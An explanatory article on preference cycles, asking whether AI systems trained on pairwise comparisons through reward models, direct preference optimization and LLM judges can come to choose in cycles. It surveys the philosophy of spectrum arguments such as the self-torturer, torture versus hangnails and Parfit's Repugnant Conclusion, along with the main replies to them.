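# Can an agent trained on pairwise comparisons be led into preference cycles?

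## What is a preference cycle, and where could training produce one?

A preference cycle is a series of strict preferences that loops back to its start, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Each preference may seem reasonable by itself, but the cycle has no best option because every option in it loses to another. Cycles matter for machine learning because developers now train AI systems on large collections of pairwise judgments. Each judgment records only that one answer is better than another, so a collection of them can contain a cycle.

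### Preferences, rankings and scores

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) uses "preference" to mean an agent's comparative evaluation, as when a person or committee prefers X to Y. An agent who strictly prefers A to B does not also prefer B to A. Indifference means that the agent values the two options equally, so it holds in both directions.

Theorists usually also assume that preferences are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for every pair of options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if, whenever A is better than B and B is better than C, A is also better than C. Where ties occur, the same rule must hold for "at least as good as".

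It is easy to doubt that preferences are complete, meaning that they have no gaps. Someone who knows which of five objects is best has no need to rank the other four. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes gaps that no amount of reflection would close, such as a person's inability to say whether she prefers the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda. This differs from a tie, because she does not regard the two losses as equally bad.

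No numerical score can match every comparison in a preference cycle. Suppose A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. A score u that gives the preferred option the higher number in each comparison must satisfy u(A) > u(B), u(B) > u(C) and u(C) > u(A). The first two inequalities give u(A) > u(C), which contradicts the third. At best, a score can agree with two of the three comparisons.

A complete and transitive ranking of finitely many options, by contrast, can always be represented by numerical scores. For example, each option's score can be the number of options it beats. If A beats B, then by transitivity A also beats everything B beats, so A's score is at least one higher. If A and B tie, they beat the same options and get the same score. Many other sets of scores would also work, since only the order of the numbers matters.

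Intransitive preferences are less of a problem if they do not form a cycle. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but regards A and C as equal or has no view on them. Scores of 3 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C still match both strict preferences. The scores are wrong only in ranking A above C, which the agent does not do. Such scores exist for every finite set of strict preferences without a cycle, but never for a set with one.

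Such a failure can arise with a row of 1,000 coffee cups, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. A drinker who cannot taste a single grain is indifferent between any two neighbouring cups, but prefers the unsweetened cup to the sweetest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's broad sense of "cyclic" covers this case, because the loop contains one strict preference and the other links are ties. In the narrower sense, every link in a preference cycle is a strict preference.

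Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent can have cyclic preferences. The best-known argument against them is the money pump, in which a trader takes an agent's money by repeatedly charging it to swap what it has for something it prefers. Donald Davidson argued instead that transitivity is part of the meaning of "prefers", as it is of "longer than". A third argument is that cyclic preferences among A, B and C give no guidance to someone who must pick one of them. This doesn't show that preferences must be fully transitive, however, because they can guide choice under much weaker conditions.

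### How many cycles chance produces

A measured rate of cycles means little without a baseline. If a fair coin settles each of the three comparisons among options A, B and C, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 equally likely outcomes. Six of them match the six possible rankings, and the other two are the cycle A over B over C over A and its reverse. A judge who guesses therefore produces a cycle in 25% of triples. So does a judge who always picks the answer shown first, as long as the order is shuffled for every pair.

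*Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (Chatterjee and Bhattacharya, 2026) studies complete sets of pairwise comparisons. Triples are the natural unit to count in these sets because every longer cycle contains a cycle of three. For example, if A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, the result between A and C always creates a cycle of three. If C beats A, then A, B and C form the cycle, and if A beats C, then A, C and D do. This argument requires a comparison between A and C, so in incomplete data a cycle of four can exist without any cycle of three.

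Guessing also produces nearly the highest possible share of cyclic triples when there are many options. For an odd number n of options, the maximum share is (n + 1)/(4(n − 2)), which is 50% for five options, 27.6% for 31, and approaches 25% as n grows. So if a judge comparing many options produces cycles in 10% of triples, the maximum it could have reached is about 25%, not 100%.

A judge with a low rate of cycles can still be wrong. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that shuffles the candidates at random and then reports every comparison in line with the shuffle. This method never produces a cycle, but its rankings are worthless because the order is random.

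### How developers train models on comparisons

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the version described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), developers first fine-tune a language model on example questions and answers, so that it responds to a request instead of merely continuing the text. The model then produces several answers to a prompt, and people mark which they prefer. Developers use these comparisons to train a scalar reward model, usually a language model whose output layer returns a single number, so that preferred answers tend to score higher. Finally, the fine-tuned model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty usually keeps the result close to the starting model.

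The judge that picks the better of two answers can be a language model instead of a human. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists these LLM judges as a source of labels that scales well but may pass on the judges' own biases. It also warns that a comparison alone can hide how strong a preference is. The label is the same whether the judge finds A slightly better than B or far better.

Direct preference optimization trains the language model on the comparisons themselves, with no separate reward model. It still assumes that the comparisons reflect a single score for each answer, as Raheja and Pochhi (2026) explain in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*. Other methods, described by Koriyama and Liang (2026) in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, learn the probability that people prefer one answer to another, then train the language model against those pairwise probabilities instead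 of a score.

Pairwise comparisons are also only one part of a modern model's training. Lambert lists them alongside instruction tuning and a newer kind of reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. An agent's final choices may therefore depend as much on other training as on the comparisons.

### Four places where a cycle could sit

A cycle could occur in the comparison data, in a scorer fitted to the data, in a model that judges pairs directly, or in the agent that acts.

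The comparison data contain a cycle when the recorded judgments form a loop, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A, even if no single judge has cyclic preferences. Sparse data can hide cycles. Pokharel and colleagues sampled 40% of possible pairs to save computation, and at that rate only 0.4³, or 6.4%, of triples have all three comparisons. When judges compare only two answers to each prompt, there are no triples to check.

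A scorer gives each answer to a prompt one number, so its rankings cannot form a cycle. Koriyama and Liang conclude that a scalar reward model cannot capture cyclic preferences. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) extends this to more complex scorers, including some that rate several qualities separately, because they also combine their ratings into a single number before choosing between answers. A scorer fitted to cyclic data must contradict some of the comparisons, and which ones depends on the fitting method. The most common method uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which an answer's chance of winning depends only on the difference in scores.

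A pairwise preference model takes two answers and returns the probability that the first is preferred, without scoring either alone. An LLM judge also compares two answers at a time. Neither design ties the verdict on A and C to the verdicts on A and B and on B and C. Such a model can therefore reproduce a cycle from its training data or produce one that the data never contained. Pairwise comparison also requires more computation. According to *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, the computation needed to rank a batch of answers with early pairwise preference models grows with the square of the number of answers.

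The agent is the language model after training, and its choices are not necessarily transitive just because the reward model's scores are. A reward model ranks the answers to a single prompt, but asking the agent to choose between A and B, then between B and C, then between C and A takes three prompts. The reward model could score "A" highest on the first, "B" on the second and "C" on the third without any contradiction among its scores, and an agent that followed them would choose in a cycle.

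### What could start a cycle

Noise is the simplest source of cycles. Suppose the true ranking is A, B, C, and a judge gets each comparison right with probability p, independently of the others. The cycle A over B over C over A requires two correct verdicts and one error, which has probability p²(1 − p). The reverse cycle requires one correct verdict and two errors, which has probability p(1 − p)², so the total probability of a cycle is p(1 − p). A judge who is right 90% of the time produces cycles in 9% of triples. One who is right 60% of the time produces them in 24%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Real judges probably err more on close calls than on clear ones, so the formula is only a guide.

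A judge with transitive preferences can give cyclic verdicts. For this reason, *Transitivity of preferences* (2011), a review that re-examines data from more than 20 studies of people and animals, requires evidence "beyond a reasonable doubt" before anyone attributes intransitive preferences to an individual.

Several judges can produce a cycle together even if none of them makes an error. Suppose Ann ranks three answers A, B, C, Ben ranks them B, C, A, and Cleo ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is called a Condorcet cycle, in which the majority preference is cyclic although every individual's ranking is transitive. A data set that pools labels from many people can contain the same kind of cycle.

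A single agent can also have cyclic preferences when it uses several criteria and different ones decide different comparisons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. Box 1 beats box 2 on the red ball, box 2 beats box 3 on the green, and box 3 beats box 1 on the blue, while all other balls tie. Some of these ties are odd, because the red ball in box 3 counts as equal to the red balls in boxes 1 and 2, even though the one in box 1 is more attractive than the one in box 2.

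Long chains of small steps differ from the other sources because more careful labelling might not remove the cycle. In a case by the philosopher Warren Quinn, a man wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may advance it by one setting, which increases his pain negligibly, and receive $10,000. He may never turn it back. Every advance looks worth taking, yet he may end up in so much pain that he would gladly give up all the money to return to 0. Some philosophers use chains like this, called spectrum arguments, to challenge transitivity itself.

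Whether an agent trained on pairwise comparisons can be led into cycles therefore depends on two questions. The first is whether a cycle in the comparison data passes into the scorer or the pairwise model, and from there into the agent's choices. The second is whether anyone can exploit those choices if they do cycle.

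## How can a chain of convincing steps end somewhere unacceptable?

A spectrum argument links two extreme options by a long series of small changes. Each change seems to make things better, or each seems to make them worse, yet comparing the two extremes directly gives the opposite verdict. Someone who accepts all of these verdicts has a preference cycle, even if they reached each one carefully.

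### The self-torturer

The man who earns $10,000 each time he turns up the current comes from *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990). The 1994 reprint gives the rules at the start. Each week, the man may first try out and compare any settings he likes. The dial then returns to its previous position, and he decides whether to advance it. He can therefore find out how setting 700 feels long before he advances that far.

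He cannot feel any difference between neighbouring settings, although settings far apart feel very different. He therefore prefers setting 1 with $10,000 to setting 0 with nothing, setting 2 with $20,000 to setting 1, and so on. After 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years, he has $10 million but would rather return to setting 0 with nothing, which completes a cycle of 1,001 options. Quinn thought most people are in a similar position, since they like to eat but also care about their appearance.

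However small the steps are, at least one must change how the man feels. Similarly, a meter that shows only whole kilovolts gives the same reading after most small increases, but one of them will move it from 0 to 1. In the version of the story in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making* (Voorhoeve and Binmore, 2005), a woman called Alice records her discomfort at each setting many times. One setting may feel different on different occasions, so each has a spread of reports, such as "no discomfort" 82% of the time and "slight discomfort" 18% of the time. Two settings feel the same, in the strict sense, if their spreads are identical. If 0 felt the same as 1, 1 the same as 2, and so on to the top, then 0 would feel the same as 1,000, which contradicts the story.

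Voorhoeve and Binmore imagine that Alice still can't tell setting 750 from setting 751 when she switches between them, and her reports are exactly the same for both. When she goes to each directly from setting 0, however, she reports "very great pain" 49% of the time at 750 and 51% at 751. Comparing two similar options directly can therefore miss a difference that shows up when each is compared with a more distant one.

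The puzzle remains if each step adds a small amount of discomfort that Alice can notice. In Voorhoeve and Binmore's illustration, she has $100,000 at setting 10 and feels slight discomfort 18% of the time. At setting 11 she has $110,000 and feels it 19% of the time. An extra $10,000 seems well worth one more percentage point of slight discomfort, and a similar trade may seem worthwhile at every later setting. Voorhoeve and Binmore think Alice should revise some of these judgments, but they accept that this version of the story contains no contradiction.

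### From torture to a hangnail

The best-known spectrum arguments trade the intensity of a pain against its duration. The philosopher Stuart Rachels devised the first of them to challenge transitivity, according to Temkin (2014), in *Rethinking the Good*, who has developed his own versions since. Carlson, in *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox*, sets out the three claims behind them, which can be labelled as follows:

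- The trade-off claim: any unpleasant experience is better than one that is only a little less intense but lasts much longer.
- The spectrum claim: there is a range of distinguishable unpleasant experiences, from extreme pain to very mild discomfort.
- The mildness claim: very mild discomfort for any length of time is preferable to extreme pain for a significant time.

The series below shows how these claims produce a cycle. The numbers are illustrative. Intensity 10 stands for torture and intensity 1 for a hangnail, and each experience lasts three times as long as the one before.

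| Experience | Intensity | Duration (years) | Intensity × duration | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 20 | Better than 2 |
| 2 | 9 | 6 | 54 | Better than 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 18 | 144 | Better than 4 |
| 4 | 7 | 54 | 378 | Better than 5 |
| 5 | 6 | 162 | 972 | Better than 6 |
| 6 | 5 | 486 | 2,430 | Better than 7 |
| 7 | 4 | 1,458 | 5,832 | Better than 8 |
| 8 | 3 | 4,374 | 13,122 | Better than 9 |
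| 9 | 2 | 13,122 | 26,244 | Better than 10 |
| 10 | 1 | 39,366 | 39,366 | Better than 1 (the cycle closes here) |

The first nine verdicts apply the trade-off claim. By transitivity, they imply that two years of torture are better than 39,366 years with a hangnail. The mildness claim implies the opposite, which is the verdict in the last row. Ten levels are probably too few, because the drop from 10 to 9 may not seem slight if 10 is torture. Adding more levels would fix this without changing the structure of the argument.

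If a judge compares every pair and allows no ties, any cycle of more than three experiences, including this one, contains a cycle of three. For example, if experience 1 is better than 6 but worse than 7, then 1, 6 and 7 form a cycle.

But if the judge compares only neighbours, the data contain no cycle. A scorer could fit all nine verdicts with scores that fall steadily from experience 1 to experience 10, which would rank torture as the best experience. The data would not show a problem until someone compared experiences further apart.

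*Hedonic Value* (Rachels, 1998) describes 26 experiences, labelled A to Z. A is one year of excruciating agony, B is 100 years of slightly less intense pain, C is 10,000 years of slightly milder pain still, and so on. By G the pain lasts a trillion years, far longer than the universe has existed. Z lasts 10⁵⁰ years, but at each moment its pain is only slightly worse than being unconscious. Anyone who doubts that 25 slight reductions can turn agony into such mild pain can use 100 experiences instead.

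It is hard to know how far to trust judgments about 10⁵⁰ years. Rachels thinks the best reply to the example is that people cannot imagine how much badness would build up over such a period, and he regards another of his examples as stronger. It involves nine headaches, each twice as long as the one before, starting at five minutes and ending at 5 × 2⁸ = 1,280 minutes, or a little over 21 hours. In eight reductions the pain falls from agonising to much milder. These durations are familiar, but it is less obvious whether the first or the last headache is worse, since some people might rather get five minutes of agony over with.

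Temkin has put a version of the argument to audiences. He asks whether it is better to suffer a pain for a certain time or a slightly less intense pain for two, three or five times as long. He also asks people to choose between two very long lives. One has 15 mosquito bites a month and two years of torture, followed by a pill that erases all memory of the torture, and the other has 16 mosquito bites a month and no torture. At a lecture in 2012, all of the roughly forty people present preferred the shorter pain, and all but one preferred the life with the extra mosquito bite. Temkin estimates that more than 95% of the thousands of people he has asked gave each of these answers. If the same people answered both questions, at least 90% of them gave both answers, which together conflict with transitivity.

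These polls were informal, however, and the audiences answered a general question about slightly milder but longer pains instead of judging every step in a series. Someone could agree in general and still disagree about a particular step, especially near the mild end.

Whether the chain produces a strict preference cycle also depends on how people judge its two ends. Pummer (2017), in *Spectrum arguments and hypersensitivity*, states the mildness claim as the view that no number of years at hangnail intensity is worse than two years at torture intensity. That is enough to contradict transitivity, but "not worse" leaves open that the two are equally bad or that neither ranks above the other. A strict cycle requires the hangnail to be better. Most of Temkin's listeners take this stronger view, and Rachels says he strongly prefers Z to A.

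The argument resembles the puzzle about baldness. Losing one hair never seems to make a man bald, yet a man who loses them all is bald. Rachels replies that the baldness puzzle depends on changes that make no difference by themselves, whereas every step in the pain series makes the experience worse. Kraut's review of Temkin's 2012 book *Rethinking the Good* also rejects the comparison. The natural solution to the baldness puzzle is to accept that a single hair can sometimes matter. The corresponding solution here would be to reject the trade-off claim, but a fact about hair gives no reason to do that.

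Pleasure works the same way. Rachels starts with a year of ecstasy and makes the pleasure slightly weaker and 100 times longer at each step. Each step seems an improvement, but the series ends with 10⁵⁰ years of what he calls "the pleasures of muzak and potatoes", which he does not consider better than the year of ecstasy.

### From ten billion people to the Repugnant Conclusion

A chain can add people instead of years, which avoids the need for impossibly long lives. One of Temkin's examples, as Kraut describes it, starts with ten people who are very seriously depressed six days a week. In the next outcome, fifty people are slightly less depressed, five days a week. Each later outcome has many more people with slightly milder depression, until an enormous number of people feel "pretty down" once a month. Each outcome seems worse than the one before, but the last seems better than the first.

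The most famous series of this kind concerns population size. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compares population A, where everyone has a very high quality of life, with population B, which has twice as many people. Everyone in B is worse off than everyone in A, but their lives are more than half as worth living. B therefore contains a greater total of whatever makes life worth living, just as two bottles that are each more than half full hold more than one full bottle does.

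Repeating this step can raise the total while steadily lowering the quality of life. Suppose A contains ten billion people, and each step doubles the population and reduces the quality of life by 40%. After nine steps there are 5.12 trillion people, with a quality of life about 1% of the original. The total is still about 5.2 times as large as in A, because each step multiplies it by 2 × 0.6 = 1.2.

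Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion is that, for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. It follows from the principle that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total of whatever makes life worth living. Parfit found the conclusion very hard to accept, and someone who shares his reaction could reject the principle.

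The step-by-step argument that Hájek and Rabinowicz call the Continuum Argument is harder to escape. It assumes only that, at each stage, enough additional people can outweigh a slight loss in the quality of life, so nobody has to add up the value of lives. If each population is better than the one before, transitivity implies that the last, Z, is better than the first, A. Someone who accepts every step but still considers A better than Z has a preference cycle. Hájek and Rabinowicz reject some of the steps because they think some populations are only "almost better" than their predecessors. They compare the argument to Condorcet's paradox about cyclic majorities.

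Parfit points out that a society might in practice have to choose between A and B, but never between A and Z. If a decision-maker with such a cycle in its preferences meets only the small choices, it may approve every one without ever facing the comparison that would make the series look unacceptable.

People also reject the end of the chain in other cases. Temkin gives the example of a flourishing human life of a million years, which most people would consider better than an oyster-like existence of any length. In another of his examples, one innocent person will suffer years of unbearable agony unless other people each give up one lick of a lollipop. Most people think no number of licks could justify the agony. Some total utilitarians disagree in all these cases, because they hold that enough small benefits outweigh any finite harm.

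### Could the steps shrink for ever?

In *Defending transitivity against Zeno's paradox* (2003), Binmore and Voorhoeve objected that Rachels's and Temkin's three claims do not entail a cycle. They compared the argument to Zeno's paradox, in which Achilles seems unable to catch the tortoise because, each time he reaches the place where it was, it has moved a little further on. He must cover an endless series of ever shorter distances, and a series of pains could similarly become milder at every step without ever becoming mild.

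For example, suppose each reduction on the table's intensity scale closes one tenth of the gap between the current intensity and 1. The intensities are then 10, 9.1, 8.29, 7.56 and so on. After 50 reductions the intensity is about 1.05, and after 100 it is about 1.0002, but it never reaches 1. Each pain could be worse than the one before without the series ever arriving at a hangnail.

In fact, there is a transitive ranking that satisfies all three claims:

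- Any pain with an intensity above 1 is worse than any discomfort with an intensity of 1 or less, regardless of how long each lasts.
- Within each of these groups, the experience with the larger product of intensity and duration is worse.

The mildness claim holds because a hangnail is always better than torture. The spectrum claim holds if intensity can vary continuously. The trade-off claim also holds, because any intensity above 1 can be reduced slightly and stay above 1, and the milder pain is then worse if it lasts long enough. The same is true of discomforts at or below 1, whose intensity can always fall slightly without reaching zero. So the three claims, understood this way, are compatible with transitivity.

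Carlson replies that the trade-off claim is ambiguous. On a weak reading, every pain can be reduced by some small amount that enough extra time would outweigh, but that amount may depend on the pain. On a strong reading, the amount is the same for every pain. The two readings differ in the same way as "everyone has a mother" and "someone is everyone's mother".

The strong reading makes the argument valid, because reductions of a fixed size ε get from intensity x to intensity y in (x − y)/ε steps, rounded up. Going from intensity 10 to intensity 1 takes nine steps if each reduction is 1 point, and 900 if each is 0.01 points. The transitive ranking above does not satisfy this reading. If the fixed reduction is 0.1, for example, a pain of intensity 1.05 falls to 0.95, and no duration can make the milder pain worse than the original.

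Carlson considers the strong reading as plausible as the weak one. He also thinks the objection fails because people can probably distinguish only a finite number of intensities, which would make an endless series of distinguishable reductions impossible. Alternatively, defenders of the argument can do without general claims and insist, as Temkin does, that at least one suitable series exists. Carlson concludes only that the comparison with Zeno does not defeat the argument, and leaves open whether the argument is sound.

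Pummer's version includes the repair from the start. He assumes a finite sequence of pain intensities from torture to a hangnail, in which neighbouring intensities differ by a barely perceptible amount, no greater than the difference between a hangnail and no pain. He also assumes that, for any number of years at one intensity, some larger number of years at a slightly lower intensity is worse.

These assumptions generate the series one duration at a time, starting with two years at torture intensity. We can choose a number n₂ such that n₂ years at the next intensity down are worse, then a number n₃ such that n₃ years at the intensity below that are worse still. Because there are finitely many intensities, repeating this step eventually gives a finite, though possibly enormous, number of years at hangnail intensity. By transitivity, that many years with a hangnail are worse than two years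 of torture.

### What changes from one comparison to the next

According to Temkin, this happens because people consider different factors in different comparisons. When they compare neighbouring pains, they roughly multiply intensity by duration. In the table, experience 2 has a product of 54 and experience 1 a product of 20, so experience 2 is worse. The same method would make experience 10 almost 2,000 times as bad as experience 1, but when comparing those two, most people instead consider how much each pain would affect the person's life. Two years of torture would affect it severely, while a hangnail would have little effect however long it lasted.

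*Reply to Persson* (Temkin, 2014) describes these as principles of limited scope, meaning that each applies to some comparisons and not others. If a principle applies to comparing A with B but not A with C, the three pairwise verdicts on A, B and C may not form a consistent ranking, even if each correctly weighs everything relevant to its pair.

Kraut's example of three baseball teams is similar to the one about boxes of Christmas ornaments. Team A always beats team B because of its pitching, B always beats C because of its batting, and C always beats A because it uses statistics to plan its strategy. If each team is better than the one it always beats, "better" forms a cycle. This is possible because the decisive factor changes with the opponent. A and B still can't each be better than the other, because "Is A better than B?" and "Is B better than A?" concern the same pair and so have the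 same decisive factor.

Temkin contrasts two views of value. On the Internal Aspects View, how good an outcome is depends only on its own features. In principle, someone could examine the outcome by itself and give it a number, such as 1,013 units of goodness. (If value is imprecise, it might be a range, such as 1,003 to 1,023.) "Better than" is then transitive, at least for precise values, because any ranking by numerical scores is transitive. The comparison between outcomes A and B also cannot depend on whether a third outcome, C, is available.

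On the Essentially Comparative View, an outcome's value depends on the alternative it is compared with. It can have one value when the alternative is B and another when the alternative is C, so we have no reason to expect "better than" to be transitive. Temkin accepts that someone could define "better" so that it must be transitive, but he thinks a definition cannot determine which factors matter in each comparison.

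The philosopher Ingmar Persson has argued that transitivity could fail even if value depends only on an outcome's own features. Temkin objects that those features would give the outcome the same value in every comparison. If X and Z have different values, Y could have the same value as X or Z, but not both. Y might seem equal to both without being so if the differences were too small to notice.

A scalar reward model gives each answer a single score, which fits the Internal Aspects View. A pairwise preference model can weigh different features depending on which two answers it compares. If the Essentially Comparative View is right about some human values, a cycle in the training comparisons might reflect those values accurately.

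Cycles also undermine a common way of making decisions. Temkin describes a buyer who has narrowed the choice to seven cars. The buyer compares two, discards the worse one, compares the winner with the next car, and decides after six comparisons. This works only if no discarded car would have beaten a later winner. Suppose there are just three cars, and A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A. The order of the comparisons then determines the result. C wins if the buyer starts with A and B, A wins if the buyer starts with B and C, and B wins if the buyer starts with A and C.

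Temkin once argued that spectrum arguments show that "better than" is not transitive. He now thinks they show only that several very plausible claims, including transitivity, cannot all be true. He compares himself to a juggler with too many fragile balls, who decides to let one fall, cannot bear to lose it, and drops another while reaching to save it.

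## Which step of a spectrum argument should be given up?

The spectrum claim, the mildness claim, transitivity and the strong reading of the trade-off claim cannot all be true. Few philosophers doubt the spectrum claim, which requires only that pains come in finely graded intensities. The remaining candidates for rejection are transitivity, the trade-off claim for at least one of the small steps, and the mildness claim's verdict on the two extremes.

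Handfield (2014), in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, suggests giving up whichever claim is least credible. The mildness claim compares only two experiences, and they differ enormously. The trade-off claim has to be right about every neighbouring pair in the series, so small doubts add up. If errors at different steps are independent, someone who is 98% sure of each of 25 steps should be only about 60% sure that all of them are right. The errors probably aren't independent, since the same intuition supports every step, so 60% may be too low. Handfield still thinks the mistake is most likely among the steps.

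### Giving up transitivity

Temkin and Rachels take seriously the possibility that every verdict in the earlier table is correct, including the last. They can explain this by saying that different factors matter in different comparisons.

In *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, Nebel (2018) argues that giving up transitivity is not enough to save the verdicts. He describes a series of 26 lives that mix pleasure and pain. Life A contains about 100 million years of mild pleasure and one year of agony. Each later life has half as many years of pleasure as the life before it, at a slightly higher intensity, and twice as many years of pain, at a slightly lower intensity. Life Z contains three years of ecstasy and about 34 million years of very mild pain.

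Each life seems worse than the one before. But someone who thinks that agony outweighs any amount of mild pleasure, and ecstasy any amount of mild pain, should consider A bad and Z good. Nebel adds the principle that anything worse than something bad is itself bad. Since A is bad and B is worse, B is bad, and the same reasoning applies to each later life through Z. This contradicts the verdict that Z is good, and the argument doesn't use transitivity.

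Temkin uses the example of hair to suggest that such principles can fail. If we repeatedly add many hairs to a head but distribute them slightly less evenly each time, each change seems to make the head hairier, yet it ends up with a six-inch bald spot and counts as bald. If "hairy" and "hairier" can have different criteria, perhaps "good" and "better" can too. Nebel replies that if extra hair helps make a head hairier, it should also help make it hairy. He adds that, for Temkin, a better outcome is one that people have most reason to prefer. Without Nebel's principle, it could be true that someone ought to want X and ought to prefer Y to X, but false that they ought to want Y.

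Nebel admits that he has no decisive argument for the principle. But rejecting it would create a problem for anyone who believes in cycles. They might have hoped that people could still use "good" and "bad" to make choices when "better" was no help, for instance by choosing a good life over a bad one. That rule is less useful if a good life can be worse than a bad one.

The philosopher Michael Huemer derives a contradiction by combining the pains into packages. He uses 100 pains, but four are enough. Suppose pain 2 is worse than pain 1, 3 is worse than 2, and 4 is worse than 3, yet 1 is worse than 4. One package contains pains 1 and 3, and the other contains pains 2 and 4. The even-numbered package seems worse than the odd-numbered one, because 2 is worse than 1 and 4 is worse than 3. But the odd-numbered package also seems worse than the even-numbered one, because 3 is worse than 2 and 1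 is worse than 4.

Huemer assumes that replacing every part of a package with something worse makes the whole package worse. Temkin discusses a case that casts doubt on this. Someone chooses 1,000 times between giving 1,000 days of pain to one person, a different one each time, and giving one day of pain to each of the same 1,010 people. Spreading the pain seems better every time, but doing so 1,000 times leaves 1,010 people with 1,000 days of pain each, while never spreading it would leave only 1,000 people with that much. But the choices in this case affect each other, because one more day of pain may do more harm to someone who already has hundreds. In Huemer's case, each pain could belong to a different person, which makes his assumption harder to deny.

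A cycle has no best option, so it is also unclear how to choose among its options. Handfield imagines someone who concludes that every choice is equally reasonable, picks at random and ends up with torture. In reply to a related objection, the money pump, Temkin and Rachels have said that a rational person would not always act on cyclic preferences. Handfield considers this reply ad hoc, and it does not explain why picking torture would be a mistake.

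Horta argues in *Betterness, Spectrum Cases and the Challenge to Transitivity in Axiology* that there are several ways to identify the best option in a whole series, whether or not transitivity holds. Carlson has proposed such a rule for the self-torturer, who should choose the latest setting that he prefers to every earlier one. Handfield objects that this rule depends on counting from setting 0, and he can see no reason to do so except that the self-torturer starts there.

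Even a good rule for whole series would not justify the car buyer's method of comparing two options at a time. In a passage quoted in *Vaulting Intuition* (Voorhoeve 2013), Temkin suggests that this method is perhaps the main reason transitivity matters. Voorhoeve thinks transitivity matters mainly because it prevents cases where every available option is worse than some other.

Voorhoeve also shows how someone could keep both transitivity and a set of verdicts that seem to form a cycle. Suppose we can save one person from death, 10,000 people from a considerable impairment, or several billion from a very slight one. Someone might help the 10,000 rather than the one, and the billions rather than the 10,000, but the one rather than the billions. On the view Voorhoeve considers, a small claim does not count when it competes with a vastly stronger one. Helping the billions while someone dies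 is then a different outcome from helping them when nobody's life is at stake. If we list the two separately, the cycle becomes a ranking:

1. Help the billions when no life is at stake.
2. Help the 10,000.
3. Save the one person from death.
4. Help the billions and let the one person die.

If all three groups need help at once, the best choice is to help the 10,000. Temkin objects that this approach saves transitivity only by preventing it from applying to the original options. The approach also means that a verdict on two options may not hold once a third becomes available.

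### Giving up one of the steps

Pummer describes two ways a step could fail. First, extra time might matter less as a pain gets longer. Suppose the badness of a pain is its intensity multiplied by d/(d + 1), where d is its duration in years. The first three experiences in the earlier table have intensities of 10, 9 and 8 and last 2, 6 and 18 years, so their badness is 6.67, 7.71 and 7.58. The third is less bad than the second, despite lasting three times as long. A hangnail of intensity 1 has a badness below 1 however long it lasts, so it never becomes as bad as two years of torture.

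This formula gives a transitive ranking, but it makes enormous increases in duration almost irrelevant. Extending the third experience from 18 years to 18 million raises its badness only from 7.58 to just under 8. Pummer shows how strange this is with a story he credits to Caspar Hare. Someone will die immediately if a coin lands heads, or suffer for a long time first if it lands tails. They can have a candy bar if it lands heads, but only if they agree to suffer, say, a million times as long if it lands tails. The formula implies they should accept the offer if the original period of pain is long enough.

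The second way is for some slight difference in intensity to outweigh any difference in duration. That happens if there is a threshold, such as the point where a pain stops being awful. Pummer finds this implausible too, because it gives a barely perceptible difference unlimited importance. He calls both ways of making slight differences in intensity too important compared with duration "hypersensitivity".

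But people who accept every step have a similar problem. Suppose we compare each pain with two years of torture. Three years of torture are worse. If enough extra time can always make up for a slight drop in intensity, then some number of years at the next intensity down is also worse than two years of torture, and so on down to the hangnail. But according to the mildness claim, no number of years with a hangnail is worse. So somewhere along the spectrum, one pain can be worse than two years of torture if it lasts long enough, but a barely milder pain can't, however long it lasts.

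This argument does not use transitivity either. Pummer finds it implausible that duration could always make up for a slight drop in intensity when we compare neighbouring pains directly, but not when we compare each of them with torture. He concludes that the three claims give at most a weak reason to reject transitivity, and he leaves open which of them is false.

Temkin's defenders can reply that comparisons with torture involve different factors. Pummer answers that his own principle should remain plausible, just as transitivity does even to Temkin, who defends that view of value. This doesn't prove the principle, but anyone who accepts a finite spectrum and the mildness claim already has to accept a sudden change somewhere in the comparisons with torture. They therefore can't easily reject a threshold between neighbours just because it would be sudden.

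Critics can also ask which step is wrong. Handfield can't say, but he points out that Temkin has a similar problem. Temkin's argument implies that transitivity fails for some set of three experiences in the series, but it doesn't show which three.

### Giving up the verdict on the extremes

Someone who trusts both the steps and transitivity must accept that enough years with a hangnail are worse than two years of torture. The usual defence of this conclusion is that people cannot imagine such long periods. A billion years of pain may be 1,000 times as bad as a million years, but nobody's emotional reaction to it is 1,000 times as strong. The philosopher John Broome similarly calls populations of tens of billions "beyond intuition".

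Pummer (2013), in *Intuitions about large number cases*, argues that when a number is too large to imagine, people can still have evidence about what they would think if they could imagine it. He compares two years of torture with minute-long hangnail pains spread across many people. Most people can imagine 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 years' worth of these pains, and many remain equally confident at each step that the torture is worse. Pummer expects that if their verdict were going to reverse at some larger number, their confidence would start to fall as they approached it.

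How much this proves depends on where the reversal would be. Pummer considers the objection that 10,000 hangnail pains, about a week's worth, seem worse than one second of torture. At the same ratio, two years of torture would equal 1.2 million years of hangnail pains. The largest number in Pummer's series, 128 years, is only about 0.01% of that, so confidence might not have started to fall by that point. Pummer replies that many people stop accepting the ratio once the torture lasts for minutes or hours, which they can easily imagine. This is probably his better argument, because it requires less extrapolation.

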